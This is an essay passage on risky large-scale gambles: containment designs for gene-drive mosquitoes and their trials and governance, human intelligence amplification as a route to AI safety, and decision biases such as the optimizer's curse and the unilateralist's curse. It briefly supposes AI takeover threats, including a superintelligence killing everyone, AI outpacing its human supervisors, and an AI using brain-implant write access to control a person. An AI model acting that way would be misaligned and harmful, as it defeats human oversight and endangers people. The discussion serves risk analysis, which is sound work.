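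Suppose that one carrier of the whole set joins a large wild population in which each mosquito leaves two surviving offspring on average. If the parts are harmless and all the copying works, the expected number of its descendants that carry the main gene in a given generation is:

| Design | After 4 generations | After 8 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gene | 1 | 1 |
| Split drive | 5 | 9 |
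| Three-part daisy chain | 11 | 37 |
| Self-sustaining drive | 16 | 256 |

The first part of a chain is likely to harm its carriers somewhat, so natural selection gradually removes it. The second part then stops spreading and declines too, and eventually the whole drive dies out.

The limit has a price. In this example people would need to release about seven times as many daisy-chain mosquitoes, or 28 times as many with a split drive, to have the same number of carriers after eight generations as with a self-sustaining drive. They would also have to return when the drive faded. (A rare rearrangement of DNA could join the parts of a daisy chain into a self-sustaining drive. Designers try to prevent this by making the parts as different from one another as they can.)

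Split drives have worked in laboratory mosquitoes, including the species that spreads dengue, but daisy chains exist mostly in computer models. In Tanzania, scientists from Imperial and the Ifakara Health Institute have engineered malaria mosquitoes that block parasites from local patients. These mosquitoes lack the cutting protein, so they can't drive the gene through a population unless scientists supply that protein.

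### Drives that need a majority

A threshold drive spreads only if it is already common. In one design, mosquitoes with one engineered and one ordinary set of genes leave fewer offspring. The rarer type then does worse, because it mates mostly with the other type. If mixed mosquitoes leave half as many offspring, a drive that starts at 60 per cent of gene copies reaches 96 per cent after eight generations, while one that starts at 40 per cent falls to 4 per cent.

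If a few modified mosquitoes strayed into the next village, they would be a small minority there, so the drive would disappear. People could also undo the release by adding enough ordinary mosquitoes to push the drive below half of the population. But in a village with 10,000 wild mosquitoes, they would have to release 15,000 modified ones to start the drive at 60 per cent, compared with about 100 to start a self-sustaining drive at 1 per cent.

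In laboratory populations of fruit flies, gene drives of this kind have both spread and died out, as the theory predicts. The closest field evidence comes from *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that spreads through mosquitoes in a similar way and makes them worse at carrying dengue. In the Indonesian city of Yogyakarta, researchers released mosquitoes with the bacterium in 12 of 24 areas chosen at random, and dengue was 77 per cent less common in those areas than in the other 12. The trial was possible because *Wolbachia* spreads slowly from one neighbourhood to the next.

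A threshold drive is better suited to changing mosquitoes than to eliminating them. If it made the local population collapse, ordinary mosquitoes would fly in from outside and soon outnumber the remaining mosquitoes carrying the drive.

### Drives that overwrite other drives

Another proposal is to prepare a second drive that could replace the first if something went wrong, by cutting it and copying itself into the gap. Researchers replaced a drive this way in yeast in 2015. In malaria mosquitoes, a team that included Imperial researchers used a simpler safeguard, a gene for a protein that disables CRISPR. A single release of males carrying the gene stopped the *doublesex* drive from collapsing a caged population.

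Neither method would fully undo a release. An overwriting drive leaves engineered DNA in the wild and may spread as far as the drive it replaces. In some models, the two drives persist together. The brake also has to reach mosquitoes before they are gone, and nobody has tried to stop a drive that had already spread several hundred kilometres. Having a brake ready would be sensible, but it would be a mistake to treat a release as reversible because one exists.

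### Testing in stages

WHO guidance recommends that developers move from laboratories to small, confined trials and then to larger open releases, with a review at each stage. Target Malaria, a research consortium led from Imperial, follows a version of this plan. News Ghana's *Inside the science* describes the early stages, in which researchers test mosquitoes in small cages, then in larger indoor spaces, and use mathematical models to predict what would happen outside.

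The consortium also planned to release mosquitoes with no gene drive before any that had one. It released several thousand sterile males in a village in Burkina Faso in 2019. Males of the next strain, called "male bias", can father up to 95 per cent sons in the laboratory, but the gene responsible is inherited in the ordinary way, so it should gradually disappear from the wild.

These releases can show how far engineered males fly, how long they live and whether wild females mate with them. The releases also give regulators and villagers practice in overseeing a trial. But they can't show how a drive would spread or what would follow if it succeeded, so the first release of a self-sustaining drive would still be a large step.

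According to Target Malaria, the team had permits for the male-bias release from Burkina Faso's biosafety and environmental agencies, approval from a health ethics committee, and agreement from the communities at the field sites. It released the mosquitoes on 11 August 2025. On 18 August the authorities told the team to suspend all its work, and on 22 August the research ministry announced that it had ended the project. APA News' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project* reports that officials sealed the buildings that held the mosquitoes and planned to destroy the remaining samples.

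The government's reasons were biosafety risks, limited impact and scientific sovereignty, according to UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves*. Opponents also dispute that the villagers freely agreed. The African Centre for Biodiversity accuses the project of intimidation and false promises. The Centre is a committed opponent and Target Malaria has an equally obvious interest, so neither account settles what happened in the villages.

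The episode does show the value of starting without a drive. The government changed its mind eleven days after the release, and it could act on that decision because the insects carried nothing that would keep spreading. If they had carried a self-sustaining drive, officials could have closed the laboratory but might have been unable to stop the drive from spreading. It could also have reached Burkina Faso's six neighbours, none of which had to approve the release.

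Work has continued in Uganda, where scientists are studying the male-bias strain in containment. Nobody has yet released a gene-drive mosquito into the wild, but Target Malaria hopes to hold field trials of a gene drive by 2030 in an African country with malaria. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *New study to evaluate genetically modified mosquitoes for malaria control in Djibouti* announces another project, which the school expects to inform larger studies.

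### Who has to agree?

International bodies have so far declined to ban gene drives. In 2016 the countries in the UN Convention on Biological Diversity rejected a moratorium and urged caution in field tests, as Scientific American's *Gene Drive Moratorium Shot Down at UN Meeting* reports. In 2024 they adopted voluntary guidance on assessing the risks, and in October 2026, at their meeting in Yerevan, further decisions on synthetic biology and the risks of modified organisms.

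A motion for a moratorium on releasing genetically engineered wild species failed by one vote at the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) meeting in Abu Dhabi in October 2025, according to Beyond GM's *IUCN votes on gene editing in conservation* (2025). IUCN's members include governments, campaign groups and Indigenous peoples' organisations. They then adopted a policy on synthetic biology with 88 per cent of the vote, according to Revive & Restore's *Innovation wins IUCN rejects moratorium adopts balanced synthetic biology framework* (2025). Beyond GM opposed the policy and Revive & Restore supported it. IUCN (2025) says the policy also covers medical uses that could affect nature, which would include a malaria drive.

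None of these decisions authorises a release or lets a country veto its neighbour's. Ifedayo Adetifa, a former head of Nigeria's disease control agency, wants African countries to assess the evidence and own the data themselves, and asks who would be liable for harm and whether anyone could stop a release. One government could answer those questions for a drive that stays local, but a whole region would have to agree before a self-sustaining drive was released. A single country's refusal could hold up a project that all the others wanted.

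### When a smaller gamble is enough

In *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* (Think Global Health), the mosquito biologist Fredros Okumu argues that countries should test gene drives themselves instead of dismissing them because of rumours. A limited drive makes this much easier to accept. A trial in a few dozen villages could show whether suppressing the mosquitoes reduces illness and how it affects the animals that eat them, with most of the risk confined to those villages. It could not rule out resistance across a continent, but it could reveal some failures before they became permanent.

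In a city or on an island, the limited version might also be good enough to keep using. Many people live close together there, so each release would protect a lot of them, and health workers could easily return to repeat it. This could limit the risk while keeping most of the benefit.

Repeated releases would be harder to sustain in the countryside. If 100,000 villages each needed a new release every two years, teams would have to make about 137 releases a day indefinitely, many of them in places where health workers already struggle to deliver nets and drugs. Target Malaria (2025) points out that modified mosquitoes could protect everyone in an area, including people without access to health care. A self-sustaining drive could do this for remote villages because it spreads without help, but that also makes it hard to recall. Any design that removed this danger would also remove much of the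 benefit.

Governments have good reason to try limited drives first, even with malaria killing 610,000 people each year, because no self-sustaining drive is ready for release. If local trials succeeded and other tools kept improving, Africa might never need to risk a self-sustaining drive. If the trials succeeded but nets and drugs kept failing in places that repeated releases couldn't reach, the case for a self-sustaining drive would be much stronger than it is now.

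## Would raising human intelligence be a good gamble in a dangerous world?

A gene drive could change nearly every mosquito in a region within a year or two. Genetic changes to people would spread much more slowly, because children inherit them in the ordinary way and take decades to grow up. Supporters of human intelligence amplification still hope to use such changes, or brain implants, to make many more people at least as able as the greatest scientists. They hope these people could solve problems that may be too hard for anyone alive today.

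Yudkowsky and Soares mostly have AI alignment in mind. They think the problem can be solved, but that humans are nowhere near solving it. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website of their book, compares today's researchers to alchemists, who couldn't tell a real way of making gold from one that only sounded convincing. An alchemist could survive being wrong, but a mistake with superintelligence might kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein would notice when they were fooling themselves.

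Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt AI development first, because researchers with amplified intelligence would need years or decades to do their work. They call amplification the most promising of several things humanity could try during the halt, and they don't offer it as a way to win the race to superintelligence.

### What could each method do?

The mildest method, embryo selection, already exists. Companies test embryos made by IVF and add up the small effects of many genetic variants into a score, which parents can use to choose a child with a lower risk of disease. The same technique can rank embryos by expected intelligence. The writer tsvibt, who works on amplification himself, reports in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* that one published score explains about 12 per cent of the variation in IQ. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, and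 a couple's embryos have about half the genetic variance of the whole population. Choosing the best of ten embryos therefore gains, on average,

$$15\times\sqrt{0.12}\times\sqrt{0.5}\times 1.54\approx 6\text{ points}$$

where 1.54 is the average lead of the highest of ten random draws, in standard deviations. The best of a thousand embryos would gain only about 12 points. Even these figures are probably too high, because such scores partly reflect differences between families, which are no help in choosing between siblings.

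Larger gains would need germline engineering, which means changing the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo so that the child's descendants can inherit the changes. Tsvibt calculates that a genome ten standard deviations above average on today's score would add at least 50 IQ points. He assumes the score would still predict IQ for genomes far beyond any that have existed. An embryo also needs the right chemical marks on its DNA to switch genes on and off, and nobody knows how to restore them reliably in an engineered cell. He considers this the main bottleneck.

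In the best-known attempt at germline editing, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui tried to alter a single gene that affects HIV infection, and in 2018 he announced the birth of twins. Raising intelligence by 50 points would require editing a great many genetic variants correctly at once. If researchers could do that in ten years, the first children would start work in about 2060.

Brain implants would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Current devices help some paralysed people control computers and ease the symptoms of Parkinson's disease, but they don't make anyone better at solving hard problems. In his overview, tsvibt says existing implants have fewer than 10,000 connections to the brain and guesses that a major effect would take more than a million. Electrodes also kill more neurons than they record from, so surgeons can't simply add more of them. Nobody can reliably predict when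 these limits will be overcome.

Even a good implant might not help people supervise AI for long. As niplav argues in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* (2021), a device that doubles a supervisor's speed loses its advantage as soon as the AI becomes twice as fast. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares likewise call the attempt to keep up "doomed". In their view, smarter people should instead find a way out of the race.

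Another, much safer way to raise intelligence is to prevent lead poisoning in children. In the discussion of *New cause area* (2026), a post in favour of amplification, one reader claims that a charity can do this for less than a dollar per IQ point. The author agreed that this would be an excellent use of money if true, but replied that the same lead can be removed only once and that humanity most needs more people at the very top of the intelligence range.

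### Why might smarter people make the world safer?

*HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025) mainly argues that good outcomes take more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and how to care for the patient afterwards. Likewise, making nuclear material melt down is easier than getting useful power from it. If people are short of ideas, more brainpower should help most with the projects that need the most ideas.

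He adds that some of these projects allow only one attempt. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but nobody will be left to learn from a superintelligence that kills everyone. People who want to make AI safe therefore have to work out much of the answer in advance, while those who only want to make it powerful can keep experimenting, because they survive every attempt before the fatal one.

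His third argument is that there would be less reason to gamble on a machine if millions of brilliant people were already curing diseases and extending lives. In Bostrom's comparison with surgery, amplification would make the patient healthier, so she would have less reason to accept a dangerous operation.

This third argument is plausible about the public, and about old or sick people who hope AI will save them. It is less convincing about companies that want the profits of AI or governments that want its military power, because cures from human scientists wouldn't satisfy either motive.

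More intelligent AI researchers might also understand the danger better. According to tsvibt, even very clever people can ignore a threat that seems distant and abstract, but the threat seems less abstract to someone who can easily work out its consequences. A company would find it harder to dismiss warnings if nearly all the most capable people gave them.

The existing evidence that greater intelligence would help is not encouraging. In the discussion of the essay's second part, a reader who assumed his own IQ to be 145 pointed out that millions of people are cleverer than he is, and that almost none of them are trying to prevent an AI catastrophe. Some may have good reasons to think the danger is small. But if they are wrong, they have missed the danger despite their intelligence, and people 50 IQ points cleverer might make the same mistake.

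### More people building dangerous AI

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, tsvibt lists every way he can think of that raising human intelligence could backfire. He doesn't believe all of them, but some give him "real pause". The most obvious is that more clever people would probably mean more people working to make AI more powerful. Many clever people already do this work because it is interesting and pays well.

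AI companies may also make better use of extra brainpower than safety researchers. Someone trying to make AI more capable can run an experiment, see whether it worked and combine the result with other people's ideas. Someone trying to make superintelligence safe can't yet test anything on a real one, and first has to understand why so many earlier ideas failed. Safety research may therefore benefit mainly from a few extraordinary people, while capability research also benefits from large numbers of fairly clever ones. If that is right, embryo selection, the only method ready to use, would help capability research more than safety research.

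Raising human intelligence might not be enough to prevent disaster even if it helped safety research as much as research on building superintelligence. Suppose that at today's pace people will know how to build a dangerous superintelligence in 40 years and how to make it safe in 60. If amplification doubles the speed of both kinds of research, those times fall to 20 and 30 years, and people still learn to build the dangerous version first.

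A halt would change this. If governments stopped work on more powerful AI but let safety research continue, and the amplified researchers were ready after 25 years, 35 of the 60 years of safety work would remain. That work would take them 17 or 18 years, so the halt would have to last about 43 years instead of 60. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares put the halt first.

Amplification could also make the halt harder to enforce. Inspectors can find huge data centres but would struggle to find a few gifted theorists with ordinary computers, and tsvibt expects theoretical research to gain the most from extra intelligence. Regulation would speed up less than research, because explaining the danger to voters and negotiating with other countries take time however clever the negotiators are.

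His list also includes risks from how other people might behave. AI companies might hurry to finish before smarter people could replace or stop them. Governments might quarrel over amplification and neglect AI. The first users of amplification might be unusually reckless, since they would have ignored the reasons for caution, and they could form a close group that shared mistakes and was trusted too much.

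In the first part of the essay, tsvibt gives a general answer to objections like these, which is that if society steers clever people into dangerous work, that is a very hard problem, and solving it may itself take more brainpower. This may be true, but it is too easy an answer, because it would justify more intelligence however much harm intelligence was doing. Some problems persist because of bad incentives, even though people understand them well.

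### Would they still want what other people want?

Value drift, a gradual or accidental change in what people care about, is a smaller worry with modestly smarter humans than with AI, because the humans would have ordinary brains and emotions. Yudkowsky and Soares describe humans as coming "pre-aligned". The risk is greatest with brain emulation, a more radical method in which scientists would scan a brain and simulate it on a computer. They would have to fill in whatever they didn't understand, and tsvibt warns that the emulation could have distorted or alien values.

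But people don't need strange values to be dangerous. He compares raising intelligence without wisdom to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. Parents, teachers and police also have long experience with ordinary people but none with people far cleverer than themselves, so they might be worse at teaching or restraining such people.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that amplified people might try to seize power, but they think the danger is manageable if those people start out visibly altruistic, become smarter only slowly and work in a well-designed institution. That may be reasonable for a small research team. However, tsvibt assumes that amplification would be open to everyone, because choosing only the morally good would be unfair and mostly impossible. That is a good reason for open access, but those who defend open access can't also rely on careful selection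 to keep amplified people from seizing power.

Open access might not happen either. If only the rich could afford amplification, their children would have yet another advantage. One critic in the discussion of *New cause area* fears that amplification could even lead to persecution, because groups have repeatedly persecuted people they believed to be genetically inferior. If Bulgaria adopted the technology and Romania banned it, he expects Bulgarians would come to look down on Romanians. The post's author replied that amplified children would vary so much that no clear line would separate them from other people, and that the technology should be cheap and widely available. Those conditions would help, but as the critic pointed out, the technology's inventors won't control how society uses it.

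Genetic changes also can't be reversed in the people who have them. Unlike a gene drive, they would be diluted over the generations if most people didn't have them, and doctors could stop making new ones. Developers also plan to use variants that many healthy people already carry, which is reassuring. But nobody has ever carried so many of them together, and a side effect that appeared at age fifty would take fifty years to discover. By then a whole generation could be affected without having agreed to the risk.

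### Could brain implants make a dictatorship permanent?

Dictators fall partly because they can't tell who is loyal. Officials hide their doubts until they see a chance to act, and crowds gather faster than police can arrest them. niplav refers readers to an analysis of brain implants as a possible cause of stable, worldwide totalitarian rule. A government might use an implant that could read thoughts to discover a plot before anyone had spoken about it. If the implant could also stimulate the brain, the government might punish disloyal thoughts with pain, or replace people's anger at it with affection.

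The danger is that implants could stop dictatorships from becoming free without stopping free countries from becoming dictatorships. Suppose that each year a free country has a 0.5 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship and a dictatorship has a 2 per cent chance of becoming free. In the long run, about 80 per cent of countries will be free. If implants then make every dictatorship permanent but have no effect on free countries, the free share will fall to 48 per cent after a century and to about 7 per cent after five centuries, even if no dictator conquers another country.

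Implants can pick up intended movements and some attempted speech, but they are nowhere near able to identify a person's political opinions. A government would also have to operate on millions of people. It would be easier to take over devices that people already had for other reasons. Each improvement to the implants would probably help patients, so there might be no obvious point at which to stop developing them.

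Another danger is that an AI connected to someone's brain might use write access, the ability to change brain activity as well as record it, to take control of that person. A read-only device would avoid this, though it would still help a government with surveillance. These are good reasons to restrict certain implants, but they don't apply to embryo selection.

### The reversal test

With so many possible dangers, people may conclude that human intelligence is best left alone. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suspect that this conclusion often results from status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. They cite a study in which Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with very reliable service, 60 per cent chose to keep it and 6 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable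 service that a second group had. In the second group, 58 per cent chose to keep their service and 6 per cent chose the more reliable one.

Their test for this bias is to ask someone who thinks raising intelligence would be bad whether lowering it would be good. If she thinks lowering it would also be bad, she is claiming that the present level is better than any level slightly above or below it. She should then explain why, because a quantity that could have many values is unlikely to be at the best one by chance.

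tsvibt applies the test to existential risk in three steps. Making humanity less intelligent would not make it safer, and the present level is unlikely to be the safest possible, so making humanity more intelligent would probably make it safer. He admits that this is not a proof.

Some people would reject his first step. They could say that a less intelligent humanity would be safer because it would take longer to invent superintelligence or engineered viruses. They may be wrong, but they aren't showing a preference for the status quo. Bostrom and Ord say something similar about the philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement but also seems to think parents already have too much influence over what their children are like.

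Someone who opposes both raising and lowering human intelligence may have a good reason. They might argue that evolution has already found the best level. Bostrom and Ord reply that evolution favours having descendants, not living well or avoiding extinction, and that conditions have changed. A larger brain once required scarce food and made birth more dangerous, but most people now have enough to eat and doctors can perform caesareans.

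Another possible explanation is the disruption the transition would cause. Making everybody four inches taller would bring few benefits and would mean replacing clothes, vehicles and buildings, so people can reasonably oppose it without thinking that present heights are ideal. Bostrom and Ord think that the disruption from raising intelligence, such as having to rewrite school lessons, would be small and temporary, while the benefits would last. Their reply is weaker if the transition itself could cause a catastrophe. Laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are now, and tsvibt acknowledges that a rapid change could weaken society's control over dangerous technology. That could happen even if a smarter world would be safer once it had adjusted.

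The risk of unknown side effects is a third explanation. Bostrom and Ord answer that unknown effects could be good as well as bad. A tribe of early hominids deciding whether to become as intelligent as modern humans could not have foreseen medicine or music. More intelligent people might also protect humanity from pandemics and from dangers nobody has noticed yet.

They are right that uncertainty alone is no reason to refuse. But they assume a medically safe method with fairly well-understood biological effects, and nobody has such a method for raising intelligence by 50 points. They also concede in a footnote that the test is less decisive for very large changes, because the best level is more likely to fall within a wide range than a narrow one. The test is therefore more useful against objections to a gain of 5 points than to a gain of 50.

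Bostrom and Ord offer a second version, the double reversal test, to deal with these explanations. Imagine that a poison in the water supply is about to cause mild brain damage, and that a safe and permanent gene therapy would exactly cancel the damage. Most people would take the therapy. Years later the poison begins to disappear, so everyone will become cleverer than before. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this. If it is good to let intelligence rise in that way, it seems good to use the therapy even if there had never been any poison.

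This argument is persuasive about the social effects of higher intelligence, which would be just as unknown when the poison disappeared as they are now. It is less persuasive about medical risk, because by then people would have used the therapy for years and would know whether it caused cancer or depression. The first people to use a real therapy would not know that.

Bostrom and Ord apply the same reasoning to unequal access. They ask anyone who thinks it would be bad for the rich to become cleverer whether it would be good for the rich to suffer slight brain damage. Few people would say yes. But Bostrom and Ord notice a limit here too. If a person has average welfare, making her either better or worse off increases inequality, so someone who cares about equality can consistently oppose both.

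### Would the benefits come too late?

A child born today won't be doing research for at least twenty years. If superintelligence arrives within fifteen, embryo selection and germline engineering will have contributed almost nothing. Critics in the discussion of *New cause area* therefore think the money would do more good in alignment research. One suggested making safe AI first, then using it to improve human intelligence. That order would be better if people now alive can make AI safe, but supporters of intelligence amplification doubt they can.

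The post's author replies that nobody should be more than about 80 per cent confident that AGI will arrive within fifteen years, and that even a small chance of having longer makes amplification worth pursuing. Suppose that smarter people would end the danger from AI in 50 years, and that extra investment now would bring this forward to 40. The benefit depends on how likely humanity is to last that long:

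| Yearly chance of an AI catastrophe | Chance of reaching year 40 | Chance of reaching year 50 | Gain from ending the danger ten years sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45% | 36% | 8 percentage points |
| 5% | 13% | 8% | 5 percentage points |
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1 percentage point |
| 20% | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.01 percentage points |

The 5 per cent row reflects a fairly pessimistic view, on which a catastrophe is more likely than not within fourteen years. Even so, cutting extinction risk by five percentage points is a very large benefit for what might be a modest amount of money. But the table assumes that amplification is certain to work. If smarter people would have only a one in five chance of ending the danger, the gain falls to one percentage point, which extra people building AI could easily cancel.

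The last row shows how little amplification can do for someone who thinks a catastrophe is very close. If a halt to AI development lowered the yearly risk from 20 to 2 per cent, the same ten years would be worth hundreds of times more. A halt would also be more useful if smarter people were growing up during it, because a delay in which nobody learns how to make AI safe only postpones the danger. The hope that smarter people will fix the problem later is therefore a poor reason to let AI development continue. Amplification is a much better gamble if governments can maintain a halt for decades and present researchers seem unlikely to solve the problem by then.

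## Who can judge such a gamble, and who may take it?

Nobody can be sure whether today's researchers could make AI safe without cleverer successors, and many of the probabilities in the earlier examples are also guesses. The people who make these guesses may be wrong, and they may stand to gain from a gamble while others bear the loss. Even careful, honest people may have no right to take such a gamble on everyone's behalf.

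### When a mistake is likelier than the disaster

Suppose scientists calculate that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of destroying the world. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of disaster if the calculation is sound. Let *r* be the calculated risk, *f* the chance that the argument is flawed, and *s* the risk of disaster if it is. The overall risk is then

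$$(1-f)\,r+f\,s$$

If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flaw would leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the risk of disaster from a flawed argument is one in a million. The overall risk is then a thousand times the calculated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

Serious mistakes are common enough for this to matter. Journals retract only about 1 biomedical paper in 16,000, but one statistical estimate is that they would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Experts can be badly wrong even when they know the stakes are high. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they neglected the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7.

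Particle colliders provide the best-known case. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State put the chance that it would convert the Earth into an exotic form of matter at less than 1 in 500 million a year. The physicists reasoned that similar collisions happen constantly in space without destroying the stars. Their argument had about thirty steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 per cent chance of a flaw somewhere. The collider had been running for five years when Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark found a flaw that the experts had missed. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because nobody would be left to observe its destruction. The flaw turned out to be harmless, because their corrected estimate was even lower, below 1 in a trillion a year.

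This reasoning raises only very low estimates of risk. If an argument puts a risk at 20 per cent and has a one in ten chance of being flawed, the overall risk is between 18 and 28 per cent, and the flaw could have made the original estimate too high or too low. The reasoning therefore gives no reason to think superintelligence is more dangerous than a pessimist already believes.

It also applies to low estimates of the danger of the status quo. Clancy's case for continuing science rests mainly on the superforecasters' yearly extinction risk of 1 in 625,000, not the biosecurity specialists' 1 in 4,375. Someone who gives the specialists a one in ten chance of being right should use about 1 in 41,000, which is about fifteen times the superforecasters' estimate.

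Ord and colleagues argue that this way of thinking would not forbid everything we can't prove safe, such as dropping a pencil. No plausible mechanism connects a pencil with the end of the world, so refusing to drop it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. Where a mechanism is plausible, they recommend that other people repeat the calculations, that a separate team try to show there is a danger, and that scientists look for independent arguments for safety. If three independent arguments each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that all three were flawed would be 1 in a billion. In practice, arguments about the same machine usually share some physics, so the improvement is smaller.

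None of these methods will produce a precise figure for an untested technology. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI with the *Challenger* space shuttle, argues that people have to work with rough, disputed probabilities whenever doing nothing is one of the options.

### Why the best-looking proposal disappoints

Suppose an official must choose among ten proposals for dealing with a serious problem, and all ten are in fact worthless. Her estimates are right on average but have a standard error, the typical size of a mistake, of 1. The best proposal will then look worth about 1.5. If the standard error is 3, it will look worth about 4.6. No single estimate is biased, but by choosing the highest she tends to choose the one with the luckiest error. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the problem its name. (They had to publish a correction in 2007 because of an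 error in one of their own simulations, though it left the main findings standing.)

If the official compares well-understood proposals with poorly understood ones, she will therefore tend to choose a poorly understood one. titotal's *The best cause will disappoint you* simulates a choice among thirty charities. Half have good evidence, and the rest are speculative charities that are equally good on average but whose estimates have errors four times as large. A speculative charity has the highest estimate 93 per cent of the time, and choosing it is usually wrong. A donor who ignored the speculative charities would save nearly twice as many lives.

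Smith and Winkler's correction is to pull each estimate towards a starting guess, such as the average value of similar proposals:

$$\text{corrected value}=\alpha\times\text{estimate}+(1-\alpha)\times\text{starting guess},\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{1+(\sigma_e/\sigma_t)^2}$$

Here *σₑ* is the standard error of the estimate and *σₜ* is how widely the true values vary. Suppose that the true values of the official's proposals average zero and have a standard deviation of 1:

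| Standard error | Highest estimate among ten | What that proposal is really worth on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 4.9 | 0.5 |

The poorly understood proposal looks more than twice as good as the other but is worth less than half as much. When every estimate has the same error, the correction doesn't change the ranking. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's post, stresses that the curse is over-optimism, which doesn't have to lead to a bad decision. But when the alternative is to do nothing, over-optimism alone can cause a bad decision by making a worthless intervention look better than the baseline.

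The correction is largest for interventions whose average result nobody knows. A wide spread of outcomes is not itself a reason for it. A bet on a fair coin has a wide spread, but its expected value can be calculated without error. Similarly, thousands of recorded cases gave Bernoulli a fair idea of what inoculation did.

For those interventions, the starting guess largely determines the answer. If drastic changes to complicated systems usually do harm, so that the starting guess is −1 instead of 0, a proposal estimated at 4.9 with a standard error of 3 has an expected value of about −0.4. A defender of a poorly understood technology therefore has to explain why it would be one of the drastic changes that work.

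As titotal admits, nobody knows the right starting guess or the true spread. Estimates that share the same errors also need a smaller correction. Some organisations make rougher adjustments. The charity evaluator GiveWell, for example, multiplies the measured benefit of treating children for parasitic worms by 0.13, because the evidence comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment.

The same selection affects fears. People think of many possible catastrophes and stop worrying about those that careful study shows to be unlikely, so some of those that still seem most alarming are ones nobody can study well. This doesn't make the fears irrational, but an advocate who exaggerates the danger of the status quo and the promise of the remedy makes the same kind of mistake about both.

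### Gambling for resurrection

Suppose a bank owes its depositors 100 and has assets of only 95. If it closes now, its owners get nothing and the government's deposit insurance pays the missing 5. The managers could instead make a bet with an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 20:

| | Assets | Owners receive | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close now | 95 | 0 | 5 |
| Bet wins | 105 | 5 | 0 |
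| Bet loses | 75 | 0 | 25 |

The bet loses 5 on average, but the owners gain 2.5 on average because their payoff can't fall below zero. The insurer's average loss rises from 5 to 12.5. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. Like the losing basketball team, the owners can ignore the size of a loss, because the insurer covers it. A government losing a war can face the same temptation if its ministers will lose power whether the defeat is moderate or terrible.

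Distressed banks have a clear incentive to gamble, but they don't always follow it. In *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* (2019), Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz write that banking researchers commonly believe such banks gamble. In *How Important is Moral Hazard for Distressed Banks?* (2020), they test this belief on banks in 1985–1994 and 2005–2014. Both periods include financial crises, but their regulations differed. On average, distressed banks borrowed less relative to their assets and reduced the measurable riskiness of their business. Ben-David and colleagues name several factors that weaken the temptation to gamble, including regulation, managers' own incentives and the value of a bank's licence, which its owners lose if it fails.

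A few banks may be reckless even if the average bank isn't, and managers may take risks the study didn't measure. Still, the study is good evidence that desperation doesn't automatically lead to bad gambles when someone is supervising. It is less reassuring about national leaders or companies developing new technology, because they often have no supervisor with comparable powers.

People can also seek risk when they would bear the whole loss themselves. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported that, in imaginary choices, 80 per cent of their subjects preferred a certain gain of 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80 per cent chance of gaining 4,000. When they turned the gains into losses, 92 per cent preferred an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, although the gamble loses 3,200 on average. This risk-seeking has the opposite effect to status quo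 bias, which can make people refuse gambles they ought to take.

The argument from a bad status quo is especially prone to this error because it presents the baseline as a loss. People who hear that "everyone alive will die" may think like Kahneman and Tversky's subjects facing a certain loss. Bernoulli avoided this error by comparing total years of life with and without inoculation, which gives the same answer whether people think of the difference as a gain or as a loss avoided.

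We can tell a justified gamble from gambling for resurrection by adding up everyone's gains and losses instead of only the decision-maker's. Inoculation passes this test, at least if contagion is under control, but the bank's bet fails. It also helps to ask whether the person proposing the gamble would still want it if she were not in trouble. A company that is about to lose a race may sincerely believe that the world needs its product immediately, but it would be more convincing if it had believed this while it was ahead.

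If a superintelligence launch went wrong, the developers would die along with everyone else. This gives them a reason to be careful, but not a strong enough one, because they might gain enormous wealth and fame from success, while their own lives are a tiny part of what they put at risk. Häggström suspects that Amodei is motivated more by glory and ambition than by money, and warns that intelligent people can still reason towards the answer they want. This is a guess about one man's character and can't show that Amodei's arguments are wrong, but it is a good reason to have somebody else check them.

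### The unilateralist's curse

Good motives are not enough either. Suppose that ten governments could each spray sulphates to cool the planet, that spraying would be harmful, and that each government has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. The chance that all ten refrain is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so the chance that at least one sprays is about 65 per cent. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse. The most optimistic government determines whether spraying happens, and the more governments there are, the more the most optimistic one is likely to overestimate the benefits.

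Their historical example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia in 1859 for hunting and "a touch of home". Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

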